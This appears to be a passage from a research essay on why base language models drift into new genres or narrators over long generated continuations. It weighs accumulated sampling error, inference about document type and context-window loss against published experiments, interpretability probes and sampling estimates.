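In the simplest task, the prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and listed, for example, 50 results as ones and zeros. The model then continued the list 200 separate times. It failed if the share of ones changed between the first and second halves of the continuations by more than a Bayesian model's would.

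When the continuation was half as long as the original list, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed on two of three coins. Failures were more common at twice the length of the list. At ten times the length, which Falck and colleagues tested only on non-GPT models, the results drifted steadily towards 1.

Other tasks were harder. Given 100 draws from a bell curve with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within 50 further draws. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records listing fever and diagnosis.

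Falck and colleagues explain the effect of length in a way similar to the error explanation. They say that a small chance of departing from correct inference at each step adds up over a long continuation. In early trials, they saw so many poor long continuations that they kept the main tests short and discarded outliers.

But this isn't clear evidence that errors compound. A list of tosses with too many ones hasn't changed genre, and the drift that Kim and colleagues found settled down instead of growing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models with instruction tuning, generally did worst, so base models may be closer to exact inference than the overall result suggests. The most relevant observation comes from a preliminary trial by Falck and colleagues, in which GPT-2 often produced unrelated content when they wrote the numbers as strings of separate digits. This looks more like a genre shift.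 They suspected that the format was rare in GPT-2's training text. If they were right, the shift followed an unfamiliar context, as the error explanation predicts.

### Predicting hidden states

A later study found much better inference on a problem that resembles document structure more closely. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,096 sequences of symbols from each of 234 hidden Markov models, the chains of unobserved states that Xie and colleagues used to represent documents. Qwen and Llama models, with no extra training for the task, then predicted the next symbol from between 4 and 2,048 preceding symbols.

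With enough context, the models' accuracy often approached that of the Viterbi algorithm, which was given the true parameters of each hidden Markov model. In the examples that Dai and colleagues show, the models' full set of probabilities also approached the correct ones, so they were doing more than identifying the most likely symbol. After more than 1,000 trials of a visual task, they predicted a mouse's choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a specialised model that neuroscientists had built.

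So the failures that Falck and colleagues found don't show that language models are generally bad at inferring hidden causes. But Dai and colleagues supplied the true sequence throughout and never had a model continue its own output. According to the error explanation, models predict well on text from outside but get worse on their own. A more direct test would be to have each model extend a sequence by 2,000 symbols and check whether the hidden states behind those symbols change as often as they should.

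The results were also best when the hidden state changed quickly and the symbols were fairly predictable. The slowest chains had a mixing rate of 0.99, which means that a state lasts 200 steps on average in a chain with two equally common states. A story that runs for 3,000 tokens before the comments start would correspond to a rate of about 0.9993, slower than anything in the experiment. But a language model was trained on many such pages, so it doesn't have to learn from a single page that comments follow stories.

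### Rising entropy and changes of genre

Even if entropy rises over a long rollout, that shows only that the model is miscalibrated, not that the text has changed genre. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, plot the entropy of several continuations of "The cat". Entropy stays within a typical band while the text is coherent, falls below it when the text repeats itself, and rises above it when the text turns to gibberish. If the text shifted into a fluent boiler manual, its entropy would presumably stay within the band, apart from a brief jump where the manual begins.

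The samples in Cao and colleagues' paper support this distinction. They chose excerpts at random from low-, medium- and high-entropy groups of Wikipedia continuations by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The medium-entropy excerpts still read like an encyclopedia. In the high-entropy group, one excerpt is mangled prose about alchemy, another is a jumble of web code, and a third lists drink flavours, announces a maple syrup recipe and then becomes incoherent. Only the third comes close to being a recognisable new document.

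Genre shifts could also cause some of the rise in entropy. Cao and colleagues compare each generated story with the rest of the human story, without the Reddit thread around it. A model might finish its story early and move on to readers' comments, as the web page did. If comments are less predictable than narrative, the model's entropy will then rise above the human baseline even though it has reproduced the page correctly. Averages over 5,000 samples can't distinguish this from real errors.

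The timing of shifts would help distinguish accumulated error from learned document structure. If errors cause shifts, the model should have assigned unusually low probability to the tokens just before them. If the model has instead learned that comments follow stories, many shifts should come after an ordinary ending.

An even better test would compare contexts of the same length. Researchers could collect 1,000 human texts and 1,000 rollouts that are all still stories after 3,000 tokens, then have the model continue each one for another 1,000 tokens. If 20 of the human stories and 50 of the generated ones changed genre, the difference would be too large to be chance, and something about the generated text would have to be causing it. Equal numbers would be strong evidence against accumulated error, because the two groups differ mainly in who wrote the context.

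### An error followed by an inference

Error and inference can also combine to cause a shift. The model assigns too much probability to something that hardly ever appears in a story, and the sampler draws it. The model then continues with the kind of document that would contain it, as in the case of the Victorian character with a cell phone.

Suppose a stray line of program code appears in real stories once per million tokens, but the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000 at each token. Over 5,000 tokens, about 0.5% of real stories and 5% of rollouts would contain such a line. Once the line is there, it may be reasonable for the model to infer that the page is a programming tutorial with a story in it, and that inference determines where the text goes next. The model's error is producing the line ten times too often.

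This also shows how the average posterior can drift. The martingale argument requires the sampler to draw each token with the probability given by exact inference. Here, strong evidence for an unusual document appears ten times too often, so the posterior for unusual documents rises on average, even if every update is correct.

The mixed account, unlike the pure-error account, predicts that the new document will suit the fault that preceded it. Researchers could insert different faults into the same stories, such as a line of code, a repeated paragraph or a date from the wrong century, then hide the fault from readers and ask them to guess it from what follows. If readers guess no better than chance, the faults are only making the text worse. If they do well, the model is using the fault as evidence, but this wouldn't show how many natural shifts begin with a fault.

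### When a model's own output is misleading evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that models shouldn't treat their own output as evidence. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the expert's choice was always right, even though the correct probability is still one half.

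Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It arises because a hidden fact, the location of the prize, determined the expert's choices but not the model's. They propose treating the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a). If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, then

P(θ | a) = 1 if θ = a, and 0 otherwise,

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

A second example, in which a gambler chooses among five slot machines, shows how the mistake builds up. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When Ortega and colleagues simulated a player that treated its own choices as the expert's, the player settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it used the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times.

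Losing didn't help because choosing a machine raises the player's confidence in it more than a loss lowers it. The choice multiplies the odds that the machine is the best, compared with any particular other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so they still double overall.

This resembles a model shifting into a new genre because of its own earlier output, except that the prize was in one of the boxes before anyone chose, while no page exists before an open-ended rollout. Ortega and colleagues allow for this second case, noting that the choice is evidence of the prize's location if it comes first and determines that location.

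The problem arises when outside text enters partway through. For example, a person might write the first page of a printed novel, the model might add an author's apology for a late chapter, and the person might then continue the novel. The model would treat the apology as evidence of fan fiction, even though it provides no information about what the person is writing, and would predict the person's next paragraph less well. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the outside text already makes the hidden facts clear, so a long and distinctive opening should protect against it.

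They also point out that a better model wouldn't remove this bias. Compounding errors should shrink as predictions improve, but a perfect predictor of the expert would still assign probability 1 to having found the prize.

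## Switches of narrator and point of view within a story

A change of narrator may come without a sign such as a comment heading or an end-of-text marker, which show where one kind of text stops and another starts. Novelists also change narrators on purpose, so a switch in a rollout could be a fault or a faithful imitation of published fiction. Telling which it is depends on what changed and where.

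### Person, viewpoint and level

Grammatical person is the choice between "I" and "he" or "she" for the main character. "I set the lamp in the window" is in the first person, and "She set the lamp in the window" is in the third.

The focal character is the one through whom the reader experiences events. A story can change its focal character while staying in the same grammatical person. For example, "She lit the lamp and wondered if he would see it" gives the woman's thoughts, and "He saw a light on shore and wondered who had lit it" gives the man's, but both sentences are in the third person.

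The narrative level is the narrator's position relative to the events. A narrator usually tells the story from outside it, but a character inside the story can start telling another one, as in "'My father drowned on a night like this,' the ferryman began." *Narrative Levels* (2014), a handbook article, compares such nested stories to Chinese boxes, because somebody in the ferryman's tale could tell a third story. Authorial comment moves the other way, from the story out to its supposed writer. Even this can be deliberate, as in the device Pier (2016) describes in *Metalepsis*, in which a narrator intrudes into the story's world or a character crosses from one level to another.

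Grammatical person is the easiest of these to check, but counting pronouns isn't enough, because characters say "I" in dialogue and some authors leave out the quotation marks around thoughts. Viewpoint is harder to check. Wiebe points out in *Tracking Point of View in Narrative* that many sentences carry no explicit mark of point of view, so readers have to infer it from context. For example, "The boat was late" could be the narrator's report or a character's worry. A change of viewpoint may therefore become visible only several sentences after it happens, which makes it hard to find the token that caused it.

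### Where the switches should come

A model should switch narrators as often as published stories with similar openings do, and in the same places, whether it is inferring its document type or copying the structure of its training text. Many of these switches should come at chapter breaks, rows of asterisks or headings that name the new narrator. The position of a switch alone therefore can't distinguish between these two explanations.

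If small errors cause the switches, many should occur mid-scene. For example, the sampler might draw a stray "I" in a third-person paragraph, and the model might then continue in the first person.

A change in point of view mid-scene isn't always an error. *Says Who?* (2024) used GPT-4o to label passages from Stephen King's novels. In a typical novel, most passages present events through a character's mind, but passages that report only what an observer could see, and a few from an all-knowing narrator, appear at regular intervals throughout. A model that copied King faithfully would therefore also vary its viewpoint within chapters. A change from "she" to "I" in the middle of a conversation is better evidence of an error, because it is rare in published stories.

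A limited context window suggests another cause. If the model loses the opening, switches should start only after the opening has left the window.

| Cause | Where switches should come | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference or copying | Where similar published stories have them | Many mid-scene changes of grammatical person |
| Accumulated error | Anywhere, and more often later in the rollout | Switches almost only at breaks |
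| Loss of the opening | Only after a fixed length, set by the window | Switches while the opening is still in view |

### How a model loses its narrator

Suppose a story begins "My name is Hannah, and I keep the lighthouse", and the model can use only the latest 1,000 tokens. While that sentence is in the window, it is strong evidence that the narrator is Hannah. Once the text grows past 1,000 tokens, the sentence drops out, and the model has to infer the narrator from the text that remains. If nothing there identifies her, the model relies on which narrators are common in such passages. It may then sample text with a different narrator, and that text becomes evidence when the model predicts later tokens.

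The text still in the window often repeats some of the lost evidence. Suppose the window holds 40 sentences, one sentence in five contains a narrator's "I", and one in 100 mentions her name. If these are spread independently, the chance that the window contains no "I" is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.01%, and the chance that it doesn't mention her name is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The story would nearly always stay in the first person, but the window would often lack the text that identifies the narrator. A long stretch of dialogue or description would make losing the "I" more likely.

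Window loss should therefore change a narrator's name, job or family more readily than it changes "I" to "she". Doubling the window should also double the length at which these changes start. Window loss mainly affects older systems with short windows, and software that deliberately shortens the context.

### How Re3 produced long stories

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) used such software with a base model in *Re3*. They aimed to generate stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, which they describe as an order of magnitude longer than those of earlier work. Their system, also called Re3, worked in four steps. First, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 expanded a short premise into a setting, characters and a three-point outline. The base version of GPT-3 then drafted the story in passages of 256 tokens, each from a new prompt containing relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and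 the end of the story so far. A third step ranked alternative drafts of each passage, and a fourth corrected contradictions about the characters.

To keep every story in the third person, the ranking step also rejected drafts with "I", "we" or "you" outside quotation marks. It rejected passages containing strings such as "copyright" or a new line beginning with "Comment", and paragraphs with a colon in the first few words, which often meant a heading for an analysis. Yang and colleagues explain that GPT-3 could revert to the style of the prompt and produce headings for story commentary or author notes. These genre shifts were evidently common enough to need a filter.

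The filter's rules missed some cases. One third-person Re3 story says that a girl feels gorgeous "just because he said hi to me", and the filter didn't check for the pronoun "me". In another story, several lines of dialogue lose their quotation marks, which leaves a character's "I" in the narration, but the story then returns to the third person and to normal quotation marks. Small errors therefore don't always compound into a change of narrator, though Re3 had an advantage over a plain rollout because each new prompt included a plan written in the third person.

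For comparison, Yang and colleagues also had the base model write 12 passages in a row from only the premise and the story so far. They kept only the last 768 tokens of this prompt, so the premise was gone by the fourth passage and the story's first 256 tokens by the fifth. The prompt for the last passage contained only the previous three. A second baseline worked the same way but used a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on several hundred long story passages.

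### What the annotators marked

Crowd workers read pairs of stories based on the same premise, one from Re3 and one from another version, and marked the problems they noticed in each. There were 100 premises, and three workers judged each pair. The table gives the share of stories marked as having a jarring change in narration or style.

| Version compared with Re3 | That version | Full Re3, same comparison |
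|---|---|---|
| Plain continuation | 20% | 15% |
| Plain continuation, fine-tuned GPT-3 | 24% | 21% |
| Re3 without the plan | 29% | 23% |
| Re3 without the ranking step | 43% | 26% |
| Re3 without the final corrections | 19% | 23% |

Only the difference for the ranking step was statistically significant. Re3's rate varied from 15% to 26% between groups of workers, a wider spread than most of the differences between systems. The workers were supposed to skim two stories in about five minutes. Their agreement on the total number of writing problems, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.04 and −0.03 in the two main comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

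Plain continuation, which had no filters, had a rate only 5 percentage points above that of full Re3. Re3 without the plan also wrote by plain continuation but kept the filters, and its rate was 6 points above that of full Re3. The filters therefore seem to have made little difference when the prompt contained just a premise and a story. With Re3's more structured prompt, however, the rate was 17 points higher without the ranking step than with full Re3.

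The likely reason is that the prompt looked more like an author's working notes than a story, with sections for characters, outlines and summaries, and commentary is a reasonable continuation of such notes. This favours inference from the prompt over accumulated error, since the stories were about equally long, and over a lost opening, since Re3 kept reintroducing its plan. But the ranking step also selected drafts for coherence and relevance, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement.

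The rates can't show whether switches come at breaks or mid-scene, because workers marked whole stories rather than places in them. The category also combined narration with style, so an abrupt change from formal to chatty prose would have counted as much as a new narrator.

### Switches in the published samples

Yang and colleagues published the stories generated from their first five premises, without selecting among them. All five that the base model produced by plain continuation run well past the point where the opening dropped out of the model's context. Three stay in the third person throughout, and one keeps the same first-person narrator.

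In the fifth, a lonely employee with no friends or family except a cat finds a bag of money. More than 1,000 words later, she is a housewife with a husband in the military, and children appear soon afterwards. The story is still told by the same "I", but the details of her life have changed, which is the kind of change that window loss predicts. Later, under a heading that announces part two of "The Story Behind The Cash", a new narrator addresses the reader and tells a story about other people. Loss of the opening doesn't explain the timing of this switch, since the heading comes long after the opening left the window. Inference and copying would both produce a switch at a heading.

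In another of the five stories, a title and an author's name appear twice between scenes, like the header of a web page or book chapter, and the story then continues with the same characters. This looks more like page text left in when the text was extracted than a change of narrator.

In a more puzzling case, the fine-tuned model's first-person story about a bakery worker breaks off at the heading "- Chase -", a common way to introduce a new narrator in online fiction. The next scene is in the first person, but within about 350 words the narrator is walking home with Chase, who is now "he". The model failed to use the heading even though it was still in the context window. It had learned that such headings occur in stories, but it did not reliably keep to the narrator they name.

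The focal character changes more freely than the grammatical person. In the story of a boy who meets a dragon, the narration follows the boy's thoughts for most of the text, then gives the dragon's opinion of the boy's looks in the middle of a scene. This might be an error, but an all-knowing narrator can do the same. Five stories are enough to show that losing the opening doesn't regularly change grammatical person, but far too few to compare the rate of switches with that in published fiction.

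### Recent measurements

The recent measurements of point-of-view consistency cover models with post-training or other fine-tuning, not plain base models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave such models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions. Their category of narrative and style errors includes sudden shifts between "I" and "she" within a scene. Depending on the system, they found between 0.002 and 0.236 errors in this category per 10,000 words, so the highest rate was about one per 42,000 words.

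The true rates are probably higher. Li, Guo and colleagues planted 200 narrative errors in test stories. o4-mini found 70 of them, and two professional web novelists found an average of 18. The crowd workers who skimmed the Re3 stories probably missed many errors too.

Confusions of perspective came on average 12% of the way into a story, while the other six error types with reported positions averaged between 34% and 49%. Losing track of the opening or steadily accumulating errors would instead make these confusions more common later in the story. The conflicting passages were also only 4.7% of the story apart on average, compared with 31% for contradictions about geography. That is about 420 words in a 9,000-word story, so the model would normally still have had the earlier passage in its context. These positions may be rough, however, since the contradicting passage came slightly before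 the original one on average.

Narrative and style errors were also almost uncorrelated with other kinds, from which Li, Guo and colleagues infer a separate mechanism. That would count against a general decline in which stories with inconsistent facts also have inconsistent narrators. But the evidence is weak, because a rare error that the checker usually misses would show little correlation with any other kind.

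Researchers could use existing tools to measure switches of narrator and point of view in base-model text. *FocalLens* (2026) cites classifiers for narrative point of view and for the narrator's relation to the story world. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) gives a prompt that has a language model divide the first 12 paragraphs of a chapter into spans where the grammatical person, focal character and access to thoughts stay the same. The model also records whether a scene break or other signal accompanies each change, which would distinguish announced switches from abrupt ones. For a long rollout, this procedure would have to run on every part of the text.

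*Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of variation in theme, emotion and style, also produced suitable base-model text. It cut 3,500 stories at four points and sampled five continuations at each point, giving 70,000 continuations per model, including the base version of OLMo 3 32B. The base models received only the story, while the post-trained models were also instructed to maintain its narrative voice, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of post-training.

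Comparing the base model's continuation with the rest of each human story would be fairer. If the model switched narrators as often as the human authors did, and mostly at breaks, there would be little reason to attribute the switches to error. If it made many more unannounced changes from "she" to "I" than they did, inference and copying would be hard to defend as explanations. Losing access to the opening couldn't explain the excess either, as long as the whole story fitted in the model's context window.

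## Evidence from inside the model

A rollout shows which kind of document sampling produced, but not which other kinds the model still gave some probability along the way. If the inference explanation is right, something inside a base model should track document type, and it should represent several types as possible for as long as the text fits more than one. Researchers can look for this in any model with public weights.

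Activations are the numbers a network computes inside its layers as it processes each token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person could name. Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes.

### Components that track narrative

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi et al., 2026) looked in three base models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) for components that track narrativity, or how much a passage is like a story. A passage's narrativity was the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, for agency (whether a few characters act and experience things), event sequencing and world building. Language models rated 13,530 passages from 18 genres, and human annotators rated another 394.

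Liu and colleagues ran the larger set through each model and recorded the average activity of every attention head, neuron and autoencoder feature. They kept the components whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama, this left 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total. They then removed the selected components and measured how much the prediction loss rose on the 394 human-rated passages. The table gives the correlation between that rise and narrativity.

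| Model | Selected features | Random features | Selected neurons | Selected attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The more a passage resembled a story, the more removing the selected features raised the loss. Removing random features produced almost no such pattern. Some of the extra loss on stories is unsurprising, because the selected features are more active there and subtracting them changes the activations more. The random sets also matched the selected ones only in number. Most autoencoder features are inactive on any given token, so removing a random set may change very little.

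The effect on generated text is stronger evidence. The researchers gave Gemma and Llama 900 short prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topic. Removing the selected features lowered the ratings of Llama's text by 1.53 points for agency, 1.20 for event sequencing and 1.03 for world building, while removing random features lowered them by at most 0.11. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama stories without knowing which features had been removed. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the story written with random features removed to be more narrative.

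One of these ablations could produce something like a genre shift. Of Llama's selected features, 416 tracked agency better than they tracked the other two ratings. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about somebody who hit a pothole and fell off. Without the agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and moved on to the first step. On average, removing these features cut the narrativity of Llama's stories from about 3.5 to 1.5, slightly below the 1.7 of its ordinary explanations.

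A low rating can also mean that the text has degenerated. Without the agency features, a story about a river became a string of nearly identical sentences about what people do at a river. However, the drop from removing all the selected features persisted when Liu and colleagues excluded prompts that led to short or repetitive text. They generated all the texts with contrastive search, which discourages repetition, so none is a plain sample from the model's own probabilities.

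Other results were weaker. Removing the agency features lowered the event-sequencing rating more than removing the event features did, and removing the world-building features had no selective effect. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short English story, removing the narrative features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points and Llama's by 6.4, relative to random removal. Gemma also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but there was no clear effect on Llama in those languages. Tests of false or unsupported answers gave mixed results.

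Many of the features seem to respond to punctuation. The activity of one Gemma feature, automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings", had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Each passage in the collection has five sentences, so a feature that responded only to full stops would have higher average activity in passages with short sentences. Stories probably have shorter sentences than legal texts or scientific abstracts. Sentence length is a clue to document type, and a model could well use it, but a feature that tracks sentence length is very different from a representation of "story".

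### From narrativity to document type

Narrativity does little to predict whether comments will follow a story. The average narrativity rating was 4.07 for Reddit stories, 3.92 for contemporary novels and 2.49 for book reviews. Features that track narrativity could help separate a novel from a review of it, but would hardly separate the novel from a story posted online. Of these two, only the online story is likely to have comments below it.

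*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) tested categories closer to document types. The researchers averaged the activations of the open model Mistral-7B over each passage and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the passage's category from that average. On machine-written text in five categories, such as narrative, instructions and code, the best probe had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On human-written web pages in eight categories, including news reports, personal blogs and discussions, the best score was 0.71. Probes did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so the information came partly from what Mistral had learned.

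The lower score is more relevant because real web pages overlap in style. Averaging over a passage also requires already knowing where the passage begins and ends, which is what we would want to find out in a rollout.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B so that some features would stay similar from one token to the next. They then joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita. The steady features changed at the joins, while those of an ordinary autoencoder varied almost from token to token. The training explains why the features were steady within each passage, but not why they changed at the joins. So activations can reveal a change of document soon after it happens, at least when researchers have joined three very different texts.

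### Own text and other text

Most of the context in a long rollout is the model's own output, so it matters whether a model treats that text differently from other text. In the entropy comparison by Asvin G. and Lindsey, base models had about the same entropy on their own answers as on other models' answers, while each of five assistants had its lowest entropy on its own. This gap was near zero in assistants with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in those with about 70 billion.

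After training on example dialogues, OLMo-3 32B had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared as the assistant's turn in a conversation. Training on preferences between answers then extended the effect to text outside the assistant's turn, and reinforcement learning increased it further.

A base model seems to treat a sampled word the same as a word from a human author. As far as this test shows, it would treat a stray line of program code that it had generated like code on a downloaded page. A model that marked the line as its own might discount it as noise. The account in which an error leads to an inference depends on the model not discounting its errors.

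Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in the base model's activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction. But this measure of surprise depends only on the token's probability, so it would not distinguish an unlikely token that the sampler drew by chance from an equally unlikely one that a novelist chose deliberately.

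The lower entropy in assistants shows only that they are more confident about how their own text continues. That confidence could just as easily make them follow a slip further as discount it.

Entropy measurements can also miss recognition altogether. Asvin G. and Lindsey told the Llama assistant that researchers might have written the start of its answer, and it often correctly reported that they had. The information behind these reports lay outside the directions that track entropy and surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this test only for the assistant, so the result may not hold for a base model.

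### How early a model settles on a topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that assistants settle on a topic before the answer begins, while base models don't. Part of their evidence comes from eight prompts that left the topic open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1 from a base model and from its assistant version. On every prompt, the base model covered more topics, and fewer of its completions were about its most common topic.

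They then supplied the first words of the answer, such as "Haggis is". The assistant's later text had higher entropy when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis, which suggests that it had already selected another food. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open request. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the supplied words narrowed the range of possible continuations. This fits a model with no plan to disrupt, but haggis is the topic in both cases, so it's unclear why the open request should leave less uncertainty than the specific one.

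If document types follow the same pattern as foods, more of the document type is determined in advance in an assistant, while in a base model it depends on which tokens are sampled.

The variety is only indirect evidence that the base model represents the alternatives, because any predictor that gives several foods a reasonable probability will produce varied completions, whatever its activations contain. Some of the variety could also arise because a base model might continue the request as a list of classroom exercises. And the model chooses a food within a sentence or two, while whether comments follow a story can stay open for thousands of tokens.

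### Genres and probabilities

The mixture formula requires a probability for each type of document that the text could still belong to, not just a representation of what the current passage is. Those probabilities should also be calibrated, so that when the model assigns comments a 25% chance, comments follow about 25% of the time.

A feature that recognises comments may be useless for forecasting them, because it has nothing to detect until the comments begin. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, found that features which detect a behaviour in existing text were poor predictors of whether it would occur later. Probes that they trained specifically to forecast predicted the most likely behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy. They studied reasoning models, but the distinction between detecting and forecasting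 applies to stories too.

A genre score also isn't a probability. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B rate stories after each sentence, from 0 to 10, on themes such as adventure. Probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model processed only the story, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a rating of 5 could mean the story is mildly adventurous, or that the model is split between 0 and 10. Bigelow and colleagues also had to correct a systematic bias in the probes' predictions, and they did so by matching the predictions to the model's ratings, not to how often any event occurred.

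A probe's output can even reflect a prior that comes from the researchers. Suppose they train the probe on equal numbers of stories with and without comments, although only 25% of real story pages have them. The odds of comments are then 1 to 1 in the training set but 1 to 3 on real pages. If the probe outputs 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, correcting for this difference gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The 90% depends on how the researchers assembled their examples, so it can't be used to infer the model's own prior about web pages.

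Artificial sequences avoid this difficulty because researchers can calculate the correct posterior. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, the kind of process that Dai and colleagues had used to test prediction. Linear probes recovered the correct posterior over hidden states from the activations, with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be perfect). Replacing the part of the activations that encodes this posterior with an unrelated value made the predictions much worse.

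So language models can hold graded probabilities over something they never observe, and use them. But Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that considers only the last three to five letters, even though its activations contained the information to do better. Similarly, a base model could represent the chance of comments correctly and still start them too often or too rarely.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary prose. Gemma-2-2B generated the text while software pushed its activations along one of eight feature directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, following a rule Jerpelea had chosen. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on 400,000 of these documents without giving it any information about the directions.

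A probe on the small model's activations predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for exact inference and 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common directions. That accuracy is respectable, since each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. But both the small model and the models in Balcells and colleagues' experiments were processing supplied text, so neither result covers a model continuing its own output.

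### Following a shift as it happens

No published study appears to have tracked a representation of document type through a shift that a base model made on its own, though the tools to do so exist.

Researchers could take a base model whose training data is public and collect story pages it wasn't trained on, with and without comments in their natural proportions. They would train a probe on activations from the story part of each page to predict whether comments begin within the next 2,000 tokens, then check the probe's calibration on other pages written by people.

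The probe would need examples from early and late in long texts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating true from false answers in an assistant could reverse within a few turns. The effect was much weaker for a science fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story, so the probe may be relatively safe to use on fiction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that models can represent their posteriors along curved surfaces, so a linear probe could also misread intermediate probabilities.

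Next, the model would generate 10,000 rollouts at temperature 1. Researchers would take a random sample of these, whether or not they later shifted, and choose fixed points in the text. From each point they would generate 100 new continuations and count how many reach comments within 2,000 tokens. If the probe gives 20% and about 20 continuations contain comments, the representation forecasts the model's behaviour well. If 50 do, a probe calibrated on human pages has failed on the model's own text, as we would expect if the error explanation is right. The standard error for 100 continuations at 20% is 4 points, so this difference would be obvious.

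In rollouts that do shift, resampling at every token near the break would show where the chance of comments rose. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) studied how GPT-3.5's likely answers changed as it wrote, and found single tokens after which its confidence in an answer suddenly rose from low to high. If the chance of comments jumped from 2% to 80% at "THE END", an ordinary ending would have caused the shift. If it jumped at a garbled word, a slip would be the more likely cause. A slow rise over several hundred tokens would suggest that evidence about the page was accumulating in the model's predictions before the text visibly changed.

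Changing the activations would test whether the representation influences the text. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were easier to steer at tokens where they were more uncertain. If a base model remains uncertain about the document type, steering it towards "page with comments" should therefore have more effect early in an ambiguous story than after a clear sign that the story comes from a printed novel. The steering should also leave the quality of the story unchanged, since damage to the text could itself cause a change in document type.

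An even stricter test would use a version of Jerpelea's experiment in which each document has one fixed direction and the small model writes the text itself. Running Gemma over that text with each of the eight directions would give the exact posterior at every token. Researchers could choose openings that give one direction a posterior of 60%, then average that direction's posterior over all the rollouts. With perfect sampling, the average would stay at 60% at any length, so a steady fall would measure how far the small model's errors were pulling its text away from the kind of document it had started.

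## Estimating the distribution over document types from samples

Probes require access to a model's activations, but anyone who can sample from a base model can estimate the probabilities behind its genre shifts by counting. The mix of documents the model writes when it starts with no text estimates its prior over document types, and the mix of continuations it writes from the middle of a story estimates its posterior. The counts also depend on the sampling settings, the classifier used to label the samples, and any later training.

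### Sampling without an opening

*LLMSurgeon* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix of a model's training text from what the model generates. If pᵢ(x) is the probability of text x within domain i, such as Wikipedia or code, the model's output follows

q(x) = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(x), where the shares πᵢ add up to 1.

The shares π are the "latent effective prior", the mix that the model's behaviour reflects. They can differ from the proportions in the training text if the model has learned some domains less well than others or if the sampling temperature distorts the output.

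The cleanest prompt is an end-of-text marker alone, but this works only if documents followed that marker in the model's training data. Otherwise researchers have to supply a few tokens of text, which give the model evidence about the document's type.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) tested this kind of estimate using SlimPajama, a public training corpus that mixes seven sources, including books, GitHub and Wikipedia, in known proportions. The researchers generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text with one random token, and sorted them with a classifier trained on the original sources. The estimated shares were close to the true ones for most sources.

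This is encouraging, but GitHub and Wikipedia are much easier to tell apart than a story alone and a story with comments below it. Choosing the first token uniformly at random also skews the sample. Suppose 5% of documents are code, but 20% of the tokens in the vocabulary nearly always begin code when they come first. About 20% of the generated texts would then be code. To recover the prior, researchers would have to draw each first token as often as real documents start with it.

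### What sixteen models wrote

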